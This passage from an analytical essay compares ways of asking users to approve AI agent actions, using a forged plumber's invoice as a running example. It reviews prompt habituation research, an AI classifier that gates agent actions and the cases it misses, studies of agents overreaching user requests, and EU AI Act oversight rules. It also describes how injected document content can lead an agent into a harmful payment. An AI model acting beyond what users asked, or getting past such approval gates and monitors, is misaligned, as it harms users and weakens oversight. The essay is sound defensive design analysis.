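In the app store experiment, about half of the students saw a permission prompt that kept changing. It had 16 versions, half of them animated, with a new set of four introduced every four days. These students also began by refusing 87 percent of the forbidden requests, but at the end of the three weeks they still refused 76 percent, compared with 55 percent for the fixed design.

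That is a large effect for a cosmetic change, but it may not carry over to agents. The students saw fewer than five prompts a day, while a coding agent can produce dozens in one task, so 16 designs would soon become familiar. Varying the design also makes imitations harder to spot, because people recognise a genuine system prompt partly by its appearance. A system could avoid this by keeping the frame constant and varying only how it presents the payee and the amount.

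Randomising the positions of the buttons may also help. In a 2007 laboratory study that Vance and colleagues summarise, people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its option buttons appeared in random positions. Someone who has learned where "Allow" is can press it without looking. Random positions break that habit, but they also slow down every legitimate approval a little.

### Requiring more effort

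Extra clicks have worked less well. At the time of Akhawe and Felt's study, Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users got past them more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84 percent of users who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they first see the warning, and then click as many times as necessary. They didn't design the study to test this, and they acknowledge that a much more laborious procedure might deter people.

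This gives some reason to doubt the new macOS dialogs, which require a separate "OK" click for each power an agent would receive. If people decide before the first click, the other buttons mostly add delay. The dialogs may still work because their wording is alarming.

Extra clicks also don't require the user to take in any information. A payment prompt could instead ask the user to type the last four digits of the plumber's account. Copying them from the prompt would at least make the user look at the number. Looking them up in an earlier payment would be safer, but few people would put up with that for every bill. That check makes sense only for rare actions, such as the first payment to a new account.

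### Asking less often

Showing fewer prompts addresses the reason people stop reading them. In a 2014 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, which Vance and colleagues also summarise, showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third. Wijesekera and colleagues propose asking only when an application's access to data is likely to surprise the user. Under that rule, an agent could open the plumber's PDF without asking but would need confirmation to pay an account the user has never paid before.

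The sandbox that removed 84 percent of Claude Code's prompts is one way to do this, but that figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts.

Claude Code's auto mode goes further by having a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decide whether to block an action. If it does, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, manual prompts return. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so Claude Code no longer normally asks those users before each shell command. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

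The classifier blocked 89.0 percent of the planted commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their judgement to the classifier's would have raised the total to 89.6 percent. However, the testers made those decisions among dozens of routine prompts. People might pay more attention if they saw only the few requests that a classifier couldn't settle, but the experiment didn't test that.

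Evidence from real use points in the same direction but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen the mode themselves, so people who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

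In the earlier tests, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some proposed code, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

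Like Chrome's critic, the classifier doesn't see the documents the agent has read, so it couldn't check the account number on the plumber's invoice. But under Anthropic's rules it would probably block the transfer. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent guesses which job from a list. The classifier blocks the action because the user never named the target. Claude might then ask the user about the account, and the outcome would again depend on whether the user reads the question.

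Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its testers missed 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if people read more carefully when prompts are rare and the stakes are obvious. The browser figures partly support this, since most people turned back at a malware warning. The next experiment on agents should test it by asking people who haven't seen a prompt all week to approve a bad payment.

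## The three units of consent compared on one task

Suppose the plumber's invoice is a forgery. A criminal has copied J. Marsh's name and the $480 but substituted an account ending in 9907. The agent needs 40 input events to complete the task, and four of them are consequential. At event 12 it saves the PDF to the user's records, at event 30 it clicks "Pay", at event 35 it replies that the money is on its way, and at event 39 it archives the email. Only the payment does harm. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare the units of consent on equal terms:

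| Unit of consent | Prompts during the task | What one answer authorises | What the agent can do an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application, granted in March | 0 | All 40 events, and everything in later tasks | Anything it could do during the task, including another payment |
| Session | 1 | All 40 events, and any others before the session ends | Nothing if the harness has closed the session, otherwise the same as with an application grant |
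| Action, with a prompt for every event | 40 | One click or keystroke | Nothing without a new prompt |
| Action, with a prompt for consequential steps | 4 | One saved file, payment, reply or archived email | Read and click, but not pay unless the gate fails to recognise the payment |

The application grant would add one prompt if the agent were new. Neither that prompt nor the session prompt could show the account ending in 9907, so a careful user who wants the plumber paid would approve both.

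### When fewer prompts protect better

A simple model shows the trade-off between asking often and asking rarely:

```
chance of stopping the harmful step  =  c × d(n)

c      the chance that a prompt covers the harmful step
d(n)   the chance that the person refuses it after seeing n prompts
```

For the application grant and the session, *c* is zero because no prompt covers the payment itself, so the result is zero however carefully the user reads. These units can still protect the user by limiting what the agent can reach, although the model leaves this out. For example, a grant that excludes the browser would block both forged and genuine payments.

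For the two per-action gates, the result depends on how quickly attention fades. If a fresh user refuses 80 percent of bad requests, and each prompt already seen lowers this chance by 3 percent of its current value, then *d(n)* = 0.8 × 0.97ⁿ. When the gate asks about every event, *c* is 1, but the payment is the 30th prompt, so the chance of stopping it is 0.8 × 0.97²⁹, or 33 percent. When the gate asks only about consequential steps, the payment is the second prompt. Even if this gate recognises only 90 percent of payments, the chance of stopping the payment is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.97, or 70 percent.

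Other assumptions can reverse the order:

| Assumptions | Prompt for every event | Prompt for consequential steps |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 33% | 70% |
| The selective gate recognises only 40% of payments | 33% | 31% |
| Attention fades by 0.5% per prompt, and the gate recognises 70% of payments | 69% | 56% |
| A fresh user refuses only 17%, attention fades by 2.4% per prompt, and the gate recognises 90% | 8% | 15% |

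Under the original assumptions, the selective gate does better than asking about everything if it recognises more than 43 percent of harmful payments. If attention fades by only 0.5 percent per prompt, the gate has to recognise 87 percent. If attention didn't fade at all, asking about everything could never do worse, although it would still take up the user's time.

The last row uses the refusal rates from Anthropic's test with a planted command. Cutting the prompts from 40 to 4 nearly doubles the protection, but about 85 percent of forged payments still go through. With users this inattentive, a prompt that people read would help more than reducing the number of prompts further.

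The model probably overstates how well the selective gate works, because an attacker can look for a form of payment that the gate doesn't detect. A value of *c* measured on ordinary payments would then be too high. The model also slightly understates how well the gate that asks about everything works, since the user might notice the wrong account number when the agent types it, before the click on "Pay". But someone who is approving without reading at event 28 is probably still not reading at event 30.

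Nobody has measured *d(n)* well for agents, and one recent experiment contradicts the idea that fewer prompts lead to more refusals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, a second left the decisions to a model, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

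The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group asked to approve every action. The rules rarely let an unrequested action through by themselves; participants had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of prompts, and 18 may be too few for fatigue to matter much. People who had written "ask" might also have felt they had already dealt with the risk. Designers can't assume that removing prompts will make people refuse more of the remaining ones.

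### The case for and against each unit

An application grant works even when the user isn't paying attention. The operating system can enforce it without knowing what a click means, and the user decides once, with no task waiting. It also suits people who use assistive software, because a prompt at every step could make the computer unusable for them. The usual objection is that the grant covers too much for too long, but defenders can reply that it doesn't have to be so broad. Someone who keeps the agent out of the browser they use for banking can't lose money this way, however tired they are. That restriction suits people who don't want an agent to make payments, but it doesn't help those who do.

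Session consent fits the way people delegate work. The user knows what the task is, agrees to it and expects the permission to end with it. If an attacker took over the agent next week, it would have to ask again. But the user agrees before anyone knows the details. To reduce that risk, the user could set limits, such as one payment of at most $500 to an account they have paid before. Those limits would block payment of the forged invoice even if nobody noticed the number 9907. However, some software would have to enforce them, and the Linux portal that provides sessions today has no information about payees.

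Per-action consent is the only unit that lets the user see the account number just before the money leaves. Its best-known weakness is that people get tired of answering prompts and switch it off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, and in 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval. Without it, they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Once automatic approval is on, *c* falls to zero. An obvious fix is to ask only about consequential steps, which works if the gate can recognise them.

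A harder objection is that the harm may not be visible in any single action, as with the raw invoice rows sent to the auditor. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. In their study, a better prompt didn't always solve the problem. When the violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw a full log or a short statement of the combined effect.

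Their solution is to track the data with software. Whenever the agent writes a file, a tracker records all of the agent's inputs as possible sources, even if the agent copied nothing from them. This wrongly links some files to sources but keeps sensitive sources from dropping out of the record. If the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of "allowed", and the gate blocks the action. In automated tests, the monitor detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. With one agent, blocking reduced the share of unsafe effects that went through from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. The detection rate is one of the few measurements of something like *c*, although the researchers wrote the test scenarios themselves.

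### Combining the units

A system can use different units of consent for different permissions. *How To Ask For Permission* (Egelman, Finifter and colleagues, 2012) proposed guidelines for choosing how a phone requests each permission. The paper's preliminary evaluation suggested that following them would reduce the number of warnings.

#### A standing grant with confirmation of irreversible steps

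*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, in which coding agents write and run scientific workflows on shared computers. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else, because a change to its own configuration file could alter its permissions. It must also ask before every workflow submission, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. An equivalent rule for a bank would require a prompt for every payment, with no "Always allow" button.

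In the invoice example, the user could easily undo saving the PDF and archiving the email, so only the payment and the reply would need prompts. Within one task, removing the other two prompts raises the chance of stopping the payment only from 70 to 72 percent. The benefit is larger if the user supervises many tasks. If the forged invoice is the tenth task of the day and attention doesn't recover between tasks, cutting the prompts from four per task to two raises the chance of stopping the payment from 23 to 42 percent.

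Thareja and colleagues report case studies in which the approval rules worked as designed, but they report no data on whether users caught mistakes. They don't plan to let agents resubmit repaired workflows unattended until they have evidence that agents can do this reliably.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) adds a category of actions that nobody can approve. Its gate applies "deny" rules first, then "allow" rules, and sends the remaining actions to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether the user can undo them and how much damage they could do. The paper also recommends limits on total damage, such as a spending cap. A cap of $500 a day wouldn't stop the forged payment, but it would keep one missed prompt from emptying the account.

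#### Limits agreed in advance

The user could also agree to limits before the agent starts. In ACE, a research system that Wang and colleagues describe, the user approves an abstract plan once instead of approving each step. The task declaration that Zhao and colleagues propose can be more specific, with rules that allow information to move from one source to one destination, forbid it, or require a person's approval. For example, a rule could require approval whenever an account number from an email ends up in a payment form.

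It is hard to get people to commit to limits. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them up. Broad categories may be part of the problem, because few people would always allow or always forbid spending money. A rule such as "only accounts I have paid before" is easier to accept, and it would stop the forged invoice. But it would also stop the first payment to a new plumber, so the user would have to make an exception, and the outcome would again depend on a prompt.

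#### A second model that chooses what the person sees

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system in which a separate model receives each proposed action with the task history and decides only whether the action needs a person's approval. Its instructions require approval for submitting a form, sending an email, making a purchase or typing sensitive information, but not for moving to another part of the page or entering a harmless search. If the model is unsure, it should ask for approval.

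This approach can recognise risky steps that aren't on any fixed list, which raises *c*. But false alarms raise *n*, and the history the model reads may contain the attacker's text. The design would be safer if the second model could add prompts but not remove them. A fixed rule would then always trigger a prompt for a recognised payment, and the model would check for other dangerous steps, such as uploading the user's bank statements.

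Yan's experiment offers some indirect support for model review. The group that left decisions to a model blocked 14.5 percentage points more of the overreach than the group with standing rules, and came within about six points of the people who judged every action. The support is indirect because the model made the decisions itself instead of choosing which ones to pass on.

### When the person's gesture grants the permission

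Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, in *User-Driven Access Control*, proposed in 2012 that operating systems remove most permission prompts and treat the user's ordinary actions as consent. In their design, taking a photo inside a messaging application works like this:

1. The application asks the system to place a camera button in its window.
2. The system draws the button, and the application can't change how it looks. The button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds.
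3. The user clicks it. The system accepts input only from physical devices, so another program can't fake the click.
4. A trusted component takes one photo and passes it to the application, which never gets general access to the camera.

The click that takes the photo also grants the permission, so there is no separate prompt that the user might approve without reading. The permission lasts only as long as the action requires, such as for one photo or until the user stops recording a video. In a study of 100 popular Android applications, only five needed permanent access to a protected resource. A malicious application could still trick people into granting permission, for example by using location buttons as the circles in a game of tic-tac-toe.

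The design fits poorly with an agent that operates the computer by sending clicks, because it relies on applications being unable to generate input for one another. If the system accepted the agent's clicks as gestures, the agent could grant itself any permission by pressing the right button. If the system rejected them, the agent would have to stop at every protected button and wait for the user, who would end up doing much of the work. An agent's click on "Pay" also isn't evidence of what the user wants, as the user's own click would be, because the model chose it, possibly after reading a forged PDF. *Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda) later brought access control based on user input to traditional operating systems, where an agent would raise the same problem.

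Part of the idea could still work at the beginning and end of a task. The user could drag the invoice into the agent's window, which would give the agent that one file without opening the whole mailbox. At the end, the bank could provide a protected "Pay" button that responds only to a physical click. Roesner and colleagues' design lets applications create such buttons for their own services, but they deliberately excluded false content from the threats they addressed. The agent has filled in the form by this point, so a genuine click could still send $480 to the account ending in 9907 unless the button also showed the payee and account.

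### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

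The article applies only to high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its start date from August 2026, the date given in older papers. Under the law as of December 2026, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

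An agent that pays a household's plumber would probably not be high-risk under the EU AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, so its requirements depend on what an agent does and whom it affects. In the paper's classification, an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk if it also assesses creditworthiness, while screening job applicants is enough to make an agent high-risk.

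A general-purpose agent's classification is less certain. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published on 19 May 2026, are influential but not strictly binding, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reads the draft as covering agents whose documentation doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses. A consent prompt wouldn't change this, because a provider can't avoid the classification through human oversight alone.

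Article 14 doesn't prescribe a unit of consent. A session with a reliable stop button could satisfy some of its requirements, and a prompt before each irreversible action could satisfy others. The requirement that a person be able to "reverse" an output favours the prompt when money is involved, since stopping the agent after the transfer doesn't bring the $480 back. The article requires confirmation of individual decisions only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions, for example in law enforcement. The legislators evidently considered case-by-case confirmation and chose not to require it generally.

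The requirement that oversight be effective does count against asking about every action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats a pause for approval before high-risk actions as a direct way to implement Article 14, but argues that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". The model above gives a similar result when the reviewer's attention fades quickly.

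Other legal scholars doubt that approval while the agent runs can be enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to stop or reverse its actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes supplementing runtime oversight with work on the agent's specification beforehand and inspection afterwards. The proposal comes closest to limits agreed in advance, and the paper suggests that the organisation using the agent might bear part of the duty.

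The article's clause on over-reliance is relevant to *d(n)*, but it requires only that providers enable people to be aware of the tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A company could warn its reviewers about automation bias and still give them 40 prompts per invoice. A European technical standard on human oversight may be more specific, but it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026.
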